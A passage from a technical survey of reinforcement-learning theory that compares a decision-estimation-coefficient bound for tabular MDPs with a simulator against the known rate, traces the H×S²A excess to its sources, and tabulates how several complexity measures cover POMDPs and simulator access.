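1. There are SA pairs, and all the error could be at one of them. The squared distance at that pair can then be as large as SAρ².
2. Values lie between 0 and H, so the average value of the next state at this pair is off by at most H√(SA) ρ.
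3. A policy may visit the pair at every step, which makes its total value off by at most H²√(SA) ρ.
4. The best policy for the reference model therefore loses at most twice this amount. The loss is at most ε if 1/ρ² = 4H⁴SA/ε².

The exploration cost is thus of order H⁴SA/ε². The class has about S²A unknown probabilities, so its estimation cost is of order S²A, up to logarithms. The general upper bound multiplies the two, which gives

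H⁴SA/ε² × S²A = H⁴S³A²/ε².

This is too large by a factor of H × S²A. The S²A part comes from estimation and equals 100,000 when S = 100 and A = 10. The table also uses H = 10 and ε = 0.1.

| What the rate counts | Queries | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Known rate | H³SA/ε² | 10^8 |
| Exploration cost alone | H⁴SA/ε² | 10^9 |
| Learning every next-state distribution by direct sampling | H⁴S²A/ε² | 10^11 |
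| Exploration cost times estimation cost | H⁴S³A²/ε² | 10^14 |

The excess has three sources. One factor of H comes from the crude second step, which allows the value of the next state to vary over its full range at every step. A variance argument like the one for the known rate should remove this factor when ε is small.

A factor of S comes from learning the whole next-state distribution for each state-action pair, although planning needs only one average per pair. After n queries, an estimated distribution over S states has a squared Hellinger error of about S/n, whereas the error in an average does not grow with S. In the example, learning the distributions means estimating 100,000 probabilities, while planning needs only 1,000 averages.

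The remaining factor of SA, or 1,000, comes from multiplying two bounds that are each reasonable alone but whose worst cases cannot occur together here. After T queries spread evenly over the pairs, the estimation bound limits the average squared error to about S²A/T. With direct sampling, every pair has an error of about this size. The exploration cost, however, allows for the entire error being at one pair, where it would be SA times as large.

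Even if learning only the SA values reduced the estimation term from S²A to SA, the bound would still exceed the known rate by a factor of H × SA. *Unified Algorithms* mentions an "optimistic" variant of the DEC for learners that estimate value functions instead of models. But the lower bounds for revealing POMDPs show that replacing the number of models with the number of value functions is not valid for every problem.

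The same excess appears online. For tabular MDPs, the DEC bound given earlier, 26H²SA/λ, also leads to H⁴S³A²/ε² after rescaling the rewards, though this counts episodes instead of queries. The generalized eluder coefficient gives the same factor S³A², since the witness rank of a tabular MDP is at most SA. The theories thus overestimate the number of samples, but they correctly predict that a simulator adds little in a small MDP.

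In large MDPs, a theory of online learning cannot account for the advantage of having a simulator. Its upper bounds still hold, because the learner can use the simulator to run episodes. But for some problems with linear optimal values, online learning takes exponentially many episodes, while learning with a simulator takes only polynomially many queries. Any measure that gives a correct upper bound for online learning must be exponentially large for these problems, so a small value of that measure cannot be necessary for efficient learning with a simulator. The DEC avoids this objection because its framework can treat simulator queries as decisions.

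### How surveys organise the results

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, sorts results by coverage, structure and objective. Coverage describes how well the data represent the states that matter, structure describes the complexity of the environment or the function class, and the objective is what the learner has to produce. Most bounds then have roughly the form

coverage × structure × a power of H × log(1/δ)/ε².

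Steier presents this as a reading aid, not a theorem. For a finite MDP learned online, the coverage factor is 1 and the structure factor is SA. The survey's rate of SAH³/ε² is measured in episodes and allows the transition rule to change from step to step, although it resembles the simulator rate above.

The scheme helps explain the factor of S in the simulator calculation. In reward-free learning, the known rate for finite MDPs is S²A/ε² times a power of H, because the learner must prepare for every possible reward function. The extra factor of S makes the estimated averages accurate for every value function instead of one. Learning whole distributions therefore takes more samples than a single known reward requires, but it is useful if the reward may change later.

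The scheme is less helpful for comparing forms of access. Steier assigns a coverage factor of 1 to both online learning and a simulator, so the scheme does not capture the exponential differences between them. The survey's table of rates has no row for either POMDPs or simulators. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats access as a separate axis, alongside coverage and the representation of the problem. This fits the known results better, because spanning capacity determines how hard a policy class is to learn with a simulator, up to a factor of H log|Π|, but does not determine this online.

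The table below compares the theories on both settings. "Imitation only" means that the theory applies to a simulator only if the learner uses the simulator to play episodes.

| Theory | POMDPs covered | Simulator covered | Sufficient | Necessary | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of environments | Any finite list | Imitation only | Yes | Only for the hardest lists | Close for locks, exponentially too large for revealing POMDPs |
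| Bellman rank, witness rank, bilinear classes | Special cases; observable and decodable POMDPs with link functions | Imitation only | Yes | No | No general lower bound |
| SAIL | Well-conditioned PSRs | Imitation only | Yes | Not shown | Polynomial upper bound |
| Generalized eluder coefficient | Generalized regular PSRs, PO-bilinear classes | Imitation only | Yes | Not shown | A²/α² above the best upper bound for one-step revealing POMDPs |
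| DEC, including versions for other goals | All episodic POMDPs | Yes | Yes, with estimation cost | Yes, without estimation cost | Revealing POMDPs: lower bound too small by at least √O; tabular simulator: upper bound too large by H × S²A |
| Spanning capacity | None | Yes, for policy classes | Yes | Yes, in the worst case | Within H log\|Π\| |
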